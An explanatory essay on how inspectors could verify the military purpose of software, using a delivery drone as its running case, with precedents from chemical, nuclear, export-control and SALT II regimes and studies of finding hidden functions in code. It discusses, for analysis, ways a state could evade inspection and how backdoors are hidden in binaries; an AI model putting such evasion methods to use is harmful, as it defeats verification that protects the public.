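# Verifying the military purpose of software: what inspection can and cannot show

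## What the inspector has to establish

Arms-control agreements limit the weapons that states may develop, keep or use, and many give each side a way to check on the other. The methods for checking were developed for physical objects such as missiles, warheads, tanks and drums of nerve agent. Military strength now also depends on software, including artificial intelligence (AI) that can steer a drone or pick out a vehicle in a video, and campaigners and researchers have proposed limits on that too. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives as examples a rule that a human must take part in decisions to use force and a ban on AI control of certain systems. States that agreed to such a rule would want to know whether the others were keeping it. Telling military from civilian uses is an old problem for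 inspectors, and software would make it harder because the program that guides a weapon can be identical to the one that guides a civilian machine.

### Verification and its standard

In diplomacy, verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether a state is keeping an agreement. Mittelsteadt takes this definition from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and warns that it can be confused with the computer scientist's use of the word, which means checking that software behaves as it should. "Formal proof" is a safer name for showing mathematically that a program meets its specification. A targeting program with such a proof could still break a treaty by doing exactly what its specification requires.

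The usual standard for inspection comes from Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, whose wording Mittelsteadt quotes from a 1996 Senate report on the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the other side breaks the limits "in any militarily significant way", the verifying state should find out "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the violator any gain. An inspector can miss small violations and still meet this standard, but detecting a large one too late counts as a failure, however good the evidence.

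Nuclear inspectors can put numbers on this standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, works under agreements that aim at "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. For plutonium, the significant quantity is 8 kilograms, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. This is roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out a bomb. Software has no such figure, since one copy of a targeting program can equip a whole fleet within minutes. The inspected state could also change the code as soon as the inspector leaves, so an inspection, as Mittelsteadt puts it, gives certainty only in the very short term.

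Nitze's standard, taken literally, is therefore harder to meet for software than for plutonium. Mittelsteadt answers that verification also has the more modest goal of deterring violations. A state that cannot be sure of escaping discovery may decide not to cheat, even if the inspector could not guarantee catching it.

### The delivery drone

Suppose a state declares a drone that a civilian company builds to survey crops and deliver parcels, and an agreement forbids drones that choose a target and drop a weapon on it without a human order. The drone carries a camera, a small computer, an object detector and a release hook. The object detector is an AI program that marks and names things in the camera image, such as a landing pad, a person, a tree or a tractor. On a survey, the drone flies up and down a field taking pictures. On a delivery, it flies to an address, looks for the landing pad,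 checks that nobody is standing on it and opens the hook. The hook can hold a two-kilogram bomb as well as it holds a two-kilogram parcel, and the inspector has to decide whether the drone is what the state declares it to be.

The software comes in several forms. Source code is the program as people write it, in text that another programmer can read. The drone's computer instead runs a binary, the machine instructions that another program produces from the source code. The object detector is a trained model. Developers showed it many labelled pictures, and training adjusted a large set of numbers, the weights, until its answers were right. Its ability to recognise a tractor is stored somewhere in those weights, not in rules that someone wrote.

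An inspector can examine any of these without running it (static inspection) or watch the program while it runs (inspection in execution), through its inputs and outputs, its internal activity, or physical traces such as power consumption. Both approaches have fundamental limits. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can predict what every program will do from its code, and a test run shows only how the software behaves under the test conditions.

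### Four meanings of "military purpose"

Rules classify software as military on four different grounds: what it can do (capability), what its developers meant it for (design intent), how it is used (use), and who uses it (user). It is easy to confuse these grounds in conversation, and they lead to different classifications.

The delivery drone can fly to a set of coordinates, find a given kind of object in its camera image and release a load above it. These capabilities are dual use, meaning they suit both civilian and military work, with no clear technical line between the two. A rule against any drone that finds an object and releases a load over it unaided would prohibit this one, along with every other delivery drone that looks for its own landing pad. A narrower rule, such as one against detectors that recognise armoured vehicles, might allow it.

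The drone passes a test of design intent because the company built it to carry parcels, and it still passes after somebody hangs a bomb from its hook.

Under a test of use, the verdict can change from one day to the next with no change to the software, and it tends to come late. Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, discuss proposals to define a cyber weapon by the choice of target, the purpose and the intended damage. They object that one can apply such a definition only after somebody has used the malware, so it does not help an agreement aimed at prevention.

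The simplest test to state is based on who uses the software. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, count as military any AI system that a state's military institutions develop, operate or use. This definition includes an army's payroll software if it contains AI, but excludes AI that a private contractor uses to bomb people.

The table below puts the same drone, with the same unaltered binary, into three situations.

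| Meaning | The company delivers a parcel | An army unit flies medicine to a base | A private contractor drops bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (finds an object and releases a load unaided) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design intent | Civilian | Civilian | Civilian |
| Use | Civilian | Arguable: military supply, but no attack | Military |
| User | Civilian | Military | Civilian |

Only capability is a property of the software, and it also depends on the machine, since code for opening a hook does nothing on a drone that has no hook. The remaining rows are facts about developers, operators and owners. These people may leave traces in the software, such as a revealing comment in the source code or a detector that has learned the outline of a tank, but an inspector still has to infer the facts about them from those traces.

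ArduPilot is a real example of software whose use differed from its design. It is an open-source autopilot, nearly twenty years old, that hobbyists use to fly drones. Its *Developer Code of Conduct* includes a pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization" of systems that run it. *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*, published by 404 Media, reported that Ukraine's security service used ArduPilot in Operation Spider Web, a June 2025 drone attack on bomber bases deep inside Russia. The service claimed to have prepared the attack for more than a year. Anyone who read the public ArduPilot code during that time would have correctly identified it as a hobbyists' autopilot. A strict user test might also have missed the case, since a security service is not obviously a "military institution".

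### What existing regimes infer purpose from

Chemists, nuclear engineers and exporters have dealt with dual use for decades, and the rules that bind them usually depend on a visible proxy for purpose.

Inspectors judge the purpose of chemicals mostly by quantity. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by its inspectorate, the OPCW, covers every toxic chemical and its precursors except where a state intends them for permitted purposes, and then only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It means the Convention doesn't need a complete list of poisons and also covers those invented after it was written. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, riot control by police, and even military purposes that do not depend on toxicity, so the prohibition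 is narrower than "military". Inspectors cannot observe intent, but they can measure quantities and ask whether a declared pesticide business needs that much. The definition of a weapons production facility uses the same reasoning. It includes plants making a chemical that could serve as a weapon and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. The Convention has a separate test for munitions, which is whether they were "specifically designed" to do harm through the chemical's toxicity, and inspectors can find evidence of that in the construction of the shell.

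Type might carry over to software, but quantity does not, because anyone with one copy can make more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises the possibility of restricting the largest AI models where developers have specialised them for military purposes, and of defining the restriction by training data, such as data about weapons. It adds that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. The drone's object detector is a small, narrow system of this kind.

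Nuclear safeguards rely on bookkeeping to detect diversion, which Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, describes as the use of nuclear material for a purpose that the agreement prohibits. The prohibited purposes depend on the type of agreement. Under a comprehensive agreement, the kind that most states have under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies that material does not go into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Under its older item-specific agreements, a state may not use the listed items to further any military purpose. The same uranium could therefore fuel a naval submarine under a comprehensive agreement, provided the state informs the IAEA and makes the required arrangement, but using it that way would breach an item-specific agreement.

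According to Carlson, inspectors are unlikely ever to find a finished bomb, so the drafters of the comprehensive agreements set the goal as detecting diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The agency may judge intended use from the available facts, and its governing board may report a state when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This shifts much of the burden of proof onto the inspected state. But in Carlson's reading, the board still needs enough evidence to find diversion more likely than not, and must first seriously consider any reasonable explanation the state offers.

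A software agreement could borrow the legal wording, but that wording relies on accounts of physical material. If eight kilograms of plutonium go missing, the accounts show a shortfall that the state has to explain. Copying the drone's control program leaves the original in place, so there is no shortfall to explain.

Export controls are the closest precedent, because they already apply to software. Many of them depend on whether an item was "specially designed" for a controlled use. The eCFR's *Specially designed*, a section of the American arms-export rules in the government's online code of regulations, covers software whose development gave it a controlled level of performance, and also software for use in or with a defence article. It excludes software if its developers knew they were making it for both military and ordinary products, or made it as a general-purpose product with no particular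 use in view. The developers must show this knowledge or intent with documents from the time, such as design concepts, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. Without them, neither exclusion is available.

A program's legal status can also change because of what other people start selling, whatever its designer intended. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies an almost identical definition to dual-use goods. Its *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain that a component or piece of software loses its "specially designed" status once an equivalent is used in ordinary civilian products that are in production, "regardless of the original design intent".

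How the "specially designed" test applies to AI is still unsettled. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that states interpret the phrase more or less strictly, and that basic learning algorithms are usually too general to fall under the controls at all. Training data is more promising as evidence, because somebody has to collect, label and prune it, and each step reflects what they want the finished model to do. Arms producers often commission their own data sets, which makes the link to military use easier to show. But software in the public domain is generally exempt, and that would cover much of what a drone needs. Catch-all controls can also apply to unlisted items, based on their end use and destination. These rules work tolerably for exporters who want a licence and fill in the forms honestly, but an inspector facing a state that is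 hiding something has to assume that the forms are meant to deceive.

### Why counting and locating fail

Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Verification in Cyberspace*, find four basic methods behind these regimes: locating items, counting them, measuring some property against a threshold, and tracing their trade. Measurement can work well on an object, as a case from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from outside, although the treaty banned only the SS-20. They carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. Both sides could check the instrument and the physics. Fujimoto and Benz see nothing comparable for AI, where methods for working out what happens inside a model are not yet mature enough for experts to accept their results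 as conclusive.

Counting does not work for software. A limit of a hundred missiles is meaningful because each additional missile costs money and takes up space, but a program can be copied at almost no cost, so a limit of a hundred copies would be meaningless. Software is also hard to locate. A file can sit on a server in another country or in pieces on several servers, and Reinhold and Reuter point out that its owner can also keep it in a hidden encrypted volume that looks like empty disk space to anyone without the password. Tracing trade depends on something crossing a border where an official might see it, which software need not do.

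An inspector who finds attack software on a government computer has not found a violation, Reinhold and Reuter argue, because security firms also write and use such tools to test their clients' defences. In their view, only the way the software is used determines whether there is a violation, and checking every use is impracticable. They think the method most likely to remain workable is measuring the extent of an activity against a threshold, based on how much electricity a computing centre draws and how much data passes through its connections. Those figures are useful for a large military cyber unit but of little help with a single drone.

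The inspector can still count the drones, photograph the hooks and trace the sale of the cameras, but the declared control program and a forbidden one would both fit on a fingernail-sized memory card.

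## Inspecting the hardware

A drone's hardware is easier to inspect than its software. An inspector can weigh the drone, take off the cover, read the part numbers and follow the wires, and a software update can't change any of these features. But Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a "smart" weapon may look a lot like a "dumb" one of the same kind. An inspector may be able to see an autonomous vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them.

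### What the parts rule out

Hardware evidence is strongest when a part is missing, because the absence limits every program the machine could ever run, while a part that is present only permits some of them. The table applies this reasoning to the delivery drone.

| Part | If the inspector finds it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Software could look for landing pads, or for tanks | No search by sight, but the drone can still fly to fixed coordinates |
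| Thermal camera | Software could find warm bodies at night, for rescue or for attack | Night work becomes harder |
| Radio receiver | Somebody could be in control | Nobody can steer after launch |
| AI chip | A large detector could run quickly | A smaller detector may still run on an ordinary processor |
| Wire from the main computer to the hook | Software could open the hook | That computer cannot open the hook, unless by radio |
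| Hook or rack | The drone can release a load | The drone cannot drop a bomb, but can carry one into its target |

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025) that if a drone seems unable to receive remote input, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously. He was more cautious in an earlier article for The National Interest, *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?*, where he called an armed platform without receivers "likely, but not necessarily" capable of autonomous strikes. The cautious version seems right, because a person can enter coordinates before take-off, and the drone then only has to fly there and release its payload. Kallenborn notes that such pre-programmed routes have not much worried arms controllers.

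Inspectors learn even less from finding a receiver. Autonomy might be, in Kallenborn's words, "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise operate remotely, and the receiver accepts a valid command whether a person or a program sent it.

An inspector can learn more from weapon mounts, because some of them have no civilian use. Many aircraft bombs need a wire that stays on the rack and pulls out the safety device as the bomb falls. Parcels don't need this wire, so a rack with a fitting for it is good evidence of design intent, much like the construction of a chemical shell. A plain hook shows only that the drone carries things.

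### Looking for AI chips

Mittelsteadt proposed in 2021 that inspectors could sometimes look for AI chips instead of examining the software. An object detector spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in any computer, does a few of these operations at once. An AI chip does many in parallel, using circuits built for multiplying and adding, and saves time by rounding the numbers and keeping its memory close to those circuits. AI chips include graphics processing units (GPUs), which can also do other work, and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are designed for one kind of task. In a deployed weapon, inspectors would look for inference chips, which run a finished model, because training happened elsewhere.

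Under the proposal, inspectors would check a machine one subsystem at a time. A subsystem is a part with its own job, such as navigation or weapon release. Mittelsteadt would presume a subsystem free of AI control if it has no AI chip of its own and is verifiably cut off from any AI outside it. The simplest way to cut it off is an air gap, meaning no wire or other link connects the two. He considers this less intrusive than reading code, since a chip's design secrets are mostly invisible to the naked eye. However, most of what an inspector would like to know is invisible too. He calls the method blunt and recommends it as a "first pass" to pick out the systems that need a closer look.

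The delivery drone fails this first check for an innocent reason. Its hook contains a small motor and no AI chip, but the motor is wired to the computer that runs the object detector, because the software must check the landing pad before it opens the hook. A bomber would have the same wire. The company could give the hook its own receiver, so that only a radio command opens it, and the drone would then appear to comply when inspected. But Mittelsteadt's isolation condition also covers AI outside the machine, and inspecting the drone cannot show whether a person or a program will send the command.

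Mittelsteadt also warns that ordinary CPUs can run AI, though often more slowly, and that they may be enough for small drones. In those cases, finding no AI chip is not sufficient for verification. He expects the method to work better on large drones and autonomous vehicles, which have to react in real time, and he suggests that a machine too slow to be a threat may not matter much to regulators. But whether a machine is too slow depends on its target. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second and analyses one picture a second covers 15 metres between pictures, which makes it far too slow to chase a car. The same drone hovering over a parked truck can spend ten seconds on each picture and still hit it.

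Kallenborn draws a firmer conclusion from the same evidence. He agrees that an AI chip does not prove autonomy, since a person may still choose the targets, but he argues that the absence of such a chip "would provide strong evidence that the system lacks ...". His own examples count against this. He mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. A turret that fires at whatever moves only has to compare successive camera images, which a cheap processor can do. His earlier article mentions loitering munitions that seek out radars, and a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal selects its target without a trained model.

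The processors now in phones and drones are a problem for both authors. Apple has built a dedicated AI circuit into its iPhone processors since 2017, and the main suppliers of processors for Android phones do much the same. The circuit shares one piece of silicon with the CPU and the graphics unit, an arrangement called a system on a chip, so a drone built around a phone-type processor carries AI hardware whether or not its designers had any use for it. Nvidia also sells small GPU boards, under the name Jetson, for civilian robots and drones. An AI chip in a machine like the delivery drone is therefore little reason for suspicion.

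An inspector can still learn something from the absence of an AI chip in the cheapest drones. Many of them fly on a microcontroller, a very simple processor that could not run a useful object detector on live video. If there is no other processor on board, the inspector can rule out such a detector running on the drone. But a hobbyist's single-board computer such as the Raspberry Pi can run a small detector on its CPU at a few pictures a second, without an AI chip. Checking for an AI chip is therefore probably the wrong test. A better one compares all the computing power on board with what the smallest adequate model would need, and inspectors would have to revise that figure as models became more efficient.

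Inspectors would also have to recognise AI chips. Mittelsteadt lists this as an open problem because the chips vary so much that no single feature identifies them all. A system on a chip is even harder to recognise because from outside it is one black package with a number printed on it. Inspectors can use the number to find the data sheet, unless the inspected state has replaced the number.

Mittelsteadt was optimistic partly because of a McKinsey estimate that, as he reported it, 70 percent of the chips in AI systems would be ASICs within five years. He took this to mean that inspectors could identify most embedded AI systems by their chips. The original estimate, by Batra, Jacobson and colleagues in *Artificial-intelligence hardware* (2018), was narrower. They expected ASICs to have about 70 percent of the market for inference at the "edge", meaning inside devices such as cars, by 2025.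 For inference in data centres, they expected CPUs to keep 50 percent of the market and ASICs to have 40 percent.

A drone is an edge device, so the slip weakens Mittelsteadt's case less than it might. Batra and colleagues also forecast that GPUs would have 20 percent of the edge inference market, which would leave about nine-tenths of it to chips that he counts as AI chips. But they measured the market in dollars, so cheap CPUs barely affect the shares, and their forecast describes ordinary buyers. A state that wants to get past an inspection can deliberately choose a CPU. And if the forecast came true in full, nearly every civilian machine with AI in it would also carry the kind of chip that the inspector was looking for.

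### Measuring a building from outside

Computing centres are harder to hide than drones. Reinhold and Reuter list five things that an observer can measure without altering any equipment inside:

- the electricity supply, and how much the site is using
- the cooling capacity, and how much heat the site gives off
- the bandwidth of its network lines, and how much data is flowing
- the number and capacity of its connections to other networks
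- the number of staff who maintain the systems

Most of these features have both a capacity and a current level of use. A site that has a supply of 50 megawatts but draws only five has room to grow, and an observer can see any increase. Inspectors can also check the readings against one another, because practically all the electricity that computers consume turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Reinhold and Reuter therefore describe such features as hard to disguise or manipulate. Inspectors would learn more by counting the processors, but they would need access to every system.

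An observer can use these figures to estimate roughly how much a site could store or process. Reinhold and Reuter think the power, cooling and bandwidth figures are most useful when recorded over time, because the record would show a new facility starting up or an old one expanding. Their example comes from a 2013 report by the security company Mandiant on Unit 61398, a suspected Chinese military hacking group. Mandiant's analysts observed, among other things, growth in bandwidth and other network infrastructure in the area where they believed the unit worked, which strengthened their conclusion that it was there. The growth was only supporting evidence, because a civilian business such as a film-streaming company would also have needed more bandwidth.

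Measurements taken from outside generally cannot show what computing is used for. An electricity meter will read ten megawatts whether a model is being trained to recognise tractors or tanks. Reinhold and Reuter state that the hardware and software of computing, and even the amount of it, are the same for civil, economic and military purposes. They even say that a state may restrict the hardware trade because of a buyer's political intentions, but cannot justify the restriction by the hardware's dual-use character.

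A power threshold also goes out of date. As processors improve, the 10-kilowatt limit in Reinhold and Reuter's example will allow markedly more computing after several years. Better algorithms also reduce the amount of computing needed for a given task. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. Nine years at that rate is twelve halvings, or roughly a four-thousandfold reduction.

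Large AI projects are still the best prospect for this kind of inspection. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. Meter readings would not be enough for the scheme it describes, which needs special monitoring hardware inside the data centres and a further data centre that both sides have verified. It rates the prospects as much worse for detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons, because of severe political challenges. The delivery drone would be hard to inspect for two reasons. It is mobile, and its object detector is small enough to train on a desktop computer with a good graphics card, which would not show up in any building's electricity bill.

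### Making a hidden difference visible

Negotiators in the 1970s faced a similar problem with the cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that could carry a nuclear or conventional warhead over short or long distances. Robert O'Neill wrote in his introduction to Huisken's monograph on these missiles that nobody could reliably deduce their range or warhead, and therefore their role, from external inspection, test flights or the aircraft that carried them. A B-52 bomber with long-range cruise missiles also looked much like one without them.

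In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count every aircraft of a heavy-bomber type as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences" indicating that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to check these differences by "national technical means", in practice mainly its own satellites. The Soviet Union, for example, undertook to give such differences to the 31 Myasishchev aircraft it used as flying tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The owner of an ambiguous aircraft had to alter it visibly or accept that it would count, so inspectors did not have to work out what it was for.

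The treaty was more lenient about how to distinguish existing bombers that carried cruise missiles from those that did not. The difference had to be externally observable but did not have to relate to function. For its B-52G bombers, the United States chose "strakelets", curved fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. Congress's auditors described them in *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (GAO, 1982). The strakelets did have some connection with the missiles, because they housed larger air inlets that helped cool the missiles' supporting equipment.

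The Air Force then planned to put strakelets on all 96 of its B-52Hs for $35 million, or about $365,000 per aircraft. Air Force engineers confirmed that the B-52H did not need the extra cooling, and the aircraft's larger engines already distinguished it from other B-52s. GAO suggested that a special marking might be enough, if the aircraft needed any marking at all. A marking costs little, but its reliability depends on the honesty of the state that paints it. A feature that the aircraft needs for the job is better evidence, because a state that leaves it off to deceive anyone watching by satellite also gives up some of the capability.

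Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The United States then exceeded the limit publicly, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported the arrival at a Texas base of the bomber that put it over.

New START, a later treaty between the United States and Russia, left a similar mark on the same aircraft. In *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers*, Scappatura and Tanter (2024) tried to show the public which of the 76 B-52Hs in service could carry nuclear weapons. By the official American count, 46 could and 30 could not. One of their clues is an external fin missing from aircraft that the Air Force has converted to carry only conventional weapons, so anyone near a runway with a long lens can collect evidence. But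 Russia complained that it could not confirm the conversions. New START expired in February 2026 (Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*).

SALT II had rules for the predecessors of delivery drones. An unarmed, pilotless, guided aircraft did not count as a cruise missile if its externally observable design set it apart from one, and neither side could convert such aircraft into long-range cruise missiles. If anyone flight-tested or deployed a pilotless aircraft to deliver weapons, every aircraft of that type counted as a weapon carrier. That last rule would be far too broad for small drones today. Soldiers in Ukraine have dropped grenades from ordinary camera drones, so whole civilian product lines would count as weapon carriers.

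To escape the rule, the drone company would have to remove a capability that a bomber needs. Suppose it replaced the hook with a winch and a mechanical latch that stays shut while a weight hangs from it. The latch would release the parcel only once it rested on the ground, so the drone couldn't drop anything from the air, whatever software it ran. An inspector could test this with a two-kilogram weight, without knowing anything about the code. This would be a functionally related difference in much the same sense as in SALT II, but the inspector would have to check it in person because a satellite couldn't detect the latch.

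The weakness is that somebody could quickly undo it. The Air Force modified its 131st missile-carrying B-52 at a base in San Antonio before sending it to its new unit, but a mechanic can change a latch in minutes, much too fast for inspectors to meet Nitze's standard of detecting a violation "in time to respond effectively". The drone could also fly into its target with the bomb still attached. Observable differences therefore suit machines whose forbidden function needs hardware that is bulky, slow to install and useless for the civilian job, such as a weapons bay in a large unmanned aircraft. They don't help when only the software differs, as with a drone that waits for a human order and one that doesn't.

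For those cases Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating gross physical features, such as size, weight, endurance and payload, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. States worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could ban all armed small drones instead of only the autonomous ones. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, regardless of warhead. Such a ban would also cover remotely piloted drones that nobody had objected to, and armies that rely on them are unlikely to agree to it.

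Lamberth and Scharre also suggest fixing the permitted behaviour in the hardware, by putting the code into memory that nobody can rewrite or into a purpose-built circuit. The state would then have to replace a chip to change the program, which is slower than sending an update and easier to guard against with a seal. But a chip with the permitted code looks the same as one with the forbidden code, so somebody still has to read what is on it.

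## Reading the code without running it

An inspector who wants to read the delivery drone's software needs the source code, the binary and the configuration. The configuration is easy to forget, but an autopilot such as ArduPilot has hundreds of settings that an operator can change without modifying the program, and one of them may determine which signal opens the hook. The source code should come with every library it uses, because the inspector can't tell what a missing library does. The inspector must also establish, by separate methods, that the binary was built from this source code.

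### From the hook back to the inputs

The next step is to map the modules, which on the drone are flight control, navigation, the radio link, the camera, the object detector and the driver for the hook. Software can draw most of the map. Iowa State University's *Comprehension-Driven Program Analysis (CPA) for Malware Detection in Android Phones* (2015) describes a tool that turns a program into a graph, with functions as points and the calls and data flows between them as lines. An analyst can click on a function and see everything that calls it.

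The inspector then finds the line that opens the hook and works backwards. In a much simplified form, the drone's code might read:

```
if at_address and pad_clear:
    open_hook()
```

The value of `at_address` depends on the satellite position and on the delivery address, which arrives by radio or in a file loaded before take-off. The value of `pad_clear` comes from the object detector, and so depends on the camera and the detector's weights. Programmers call this kind of tracing "slicing" because it isolates the statements that can affect one result. Berzins (2018), in *Automated Methods for Cyber Test and Evaluation*, recommends slicing for finding code that has no effect on a program's official outputs and may be there for some other reason.

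The trace shows that the drone's hook can open without an order from a person. The inspection could stop there if the agreement banned every unaided release, but it bans only the unaided release of weapons, and those two lines do the same thing whatever is hanging from the hook.

The inspector also looks for data that would make sense only for certain targets, such as the coordinates of an air base or the frequency of a military radar. The best-known success of this kind is the analysis of Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. It spread widely among Windows computers, but Kothari, Santhanam and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Cyber-Physical Malware* that its payload was meant only for industrial control systems with a particular configuration.

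Analysts at the security company Symantec had no source code for Stuxnet, but they worked out from the binary that one part of the payload stayed inactive unless the equipment included at least 33 frequency converters from either of two makers, one Finnish and one Iranian. These converters set the speed of electric motors, and they had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Few machines need motors that fast, and the United States controls exports of converters that exceed 600 hertz because uranium centrifuges use them. Another part of the code dealt with six groups of 164 devices. IAEA inspectors had already reported that Iran arranged the centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant in groups of 164.

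Analysts could connect these numbers, including 164, to Natanz only by comparing them with export-control lists and inspectors' reports. Stuxnet's developers also had little choice about including the numbers, because the worm had to recognise its target unaided, inside a plant where they could not steer it. A drone's operator can enter the coordinates on the morning of the attack, so the code need not contain them. Whatever the drone's detector has learned about tanks is in its weights, where a search for suspicious constants will not find it.

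Developers can also encrypt such data. Part of the Gauss malware, which Kaspersky described in 2012, can be decrypted only with a key derived from settings on the intended victim's computer, and no one appears to have read it yet.

### When there is only a binary

If a state refuses to hand over source code, or an inspector has only a captured drone, the inspector may have to work from the binary. Compiling source code into a binary removes much of what a reader relies on. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) shows how. Variable and function names disappear, and the compiler merges short functions into longer ones and reorders instructions to make the program faster. A decompiler, which reconstructs approximate source code, invents replacement names, so `pad_clear` might come back as `bVar49` and the function that opens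 the hook as `FUN_00130550`.

How much an inspector can recover depends partly on the programming language. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, handled programs written in C well. It took 40 minutes to load a 50-megabyte web server written in Go and then produced incorrect output. IDA Pro, a commercial alternative, needed five minutes and gave usable results.

Calls to the operating system and constants such as Stuxnet's 807 and 1,210 usually survive compilation. An inspector can also narrow the question. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues' *Firmalice* (2015) presents a tool that searches a device's built-in software for ways to reach a privileged operation without the proper login. They tested it on three commercial devices and detected such backdoors in two. In the third, the backdoor was useless to an attacker who lacked a certain set of credentials. On a drone,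 the privileged operation would be opening the hook, but someone has to specify that before the search begins.

Ernst, Just and colleagues (2014) argue in *Collaborative Verification of Information Flow for a High-Assurance App Store* that customers with high security needs should insist on source code. Treaty negotiators could do the same, though a military supplier has more to lose by sharing its code than the maker of a phone app does.

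### How often people and AI agents find hidden functions

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has measured how well skilled readers find deliberately hidden functions. In its Automated Program Analysis for Cybersecurity programme (APAC), which began in 2012, hired "red teams" wrote phone apps, most containing a harmful function, and research teams tried to find it. Fraser (2015), in *Demonstrating the Absence of Malice in Commodity Software*, describes one such app, a video game that searched the local network for other players for 30 seconds. A hidden trigger extended the search to eight hours, long enough for the user to carry the phone into a private network. The red team had split this function into 30 to 40 pieces and scattered them through 10,000 lines of code.

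Iowa State University's team found the planted function in 57 of 62 malicious apps in the first phase and spent about an hour on each app. The red teams then made the functions subtler, and in the second phase the team found 18 of 25 and needed about nine hours per app. It missed 8 percent of the malicious apps in the first phase and 28 percent in the second, when DARPA's goal was less than 5 percent. The team's report gives lower figures, 6.5 and 25 percent, because it divides the misses by all the apps, including the harmless ones. In one round with a five-hour limit, the team found none of the three planted functions.

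The length of the program made little difference to the team's results. The hardest part for analysts was thinking of what to look for. Both the Iowa State team and Ernst's team at the University of Washington missed a backup app that swapped digits in phone numbers, because the app did its job incorrectly but sent nothing anywhere it shouldn't.

Better tools did help. In one batch of apps, a control team of four doctoral students with ordinary tools took an average of 9.5 hours per app and judged 60 percent correctly, while Ernst and colleagues took 42 minutes and judged 80 percent correctly. Fraser, who managed the programme, reported that after three years analysts with APAC tools could check about one app a day with at least 80 percent accuracy. Most of the apps were malicious, however, which makes these results less impressive. In Iowa State's set, 87 of the 105 apps were malicious,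 so an analyst who called every app malicious without reading it would have been right 83 percent of the time, though without any evidence to point to. An arms inspector would face the opposite mix, mostly harmless code and perhaps one prohibited program.

Fraser thought the people checking the software had one advantage, because the adversary has to submit it without knowing which analyses they will run. A treaty would probably remove that advantage, since states tend to negotiate inspection methods in detail and write them down.

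A second programme, Vetting Commodity IT Software and Firmware (VET), moved from phone apps to the software inside printers, computers and other office equipment. According to DARPA's *Vetting Commodity IT Software and Firmware*, it aimed to show that analysts could rule out broad classes of hidden functions, even on devices an adversary had rigged to deceive diagnostic tests. Analysts would first list what an adversary might hide in a given device and then check for each item. *Firmalice* came out of this work. The list covers only what the analysts thought of, and Fraser admitted that it is hard to say with confidence "I have thought of all the possible malicious scenarios".

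AI agents now do some of this reading. In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, an agent that takes a file apart and decides whether it is malicious. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports a test on Windows drivers, small programs that operate hardware, in which the agent found 83 percent of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the harmless ones. A harder test used roughly 4,000 files that were waiting for human experts, according to SecurityWeek. In that test, the agent found only 26 percent of the malware, with a false alarm rate of 4 percent (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Some coverage cited a figure of "nine out of ten", which is the share of flagged files that were malicious and doesn't account for the malware the agent missed.

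Grabowski and colleagues gave AI agents a task closer to an inspector's. They added backdoors to open-source network programs, such as web servers, compiled them, and removed the remaining names. The agents received the binaries along with Ghidra and similar tools, and had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 49 percent of the tasks. Across all the models, agents reported a backdoor in 28 percent of the runs on clean binaries.

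Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor that the team had added to a program that assigns network addresses. The backdoor's seven lines let anyone who sent the program a certain kind of message run commands on the machine. The model found the function and the line that ran the command, but classed this as the program's normal way of running scripts without checking where the command came from. Tracing the input backwards, as with the drone's hook, would have exposed the backdoor.

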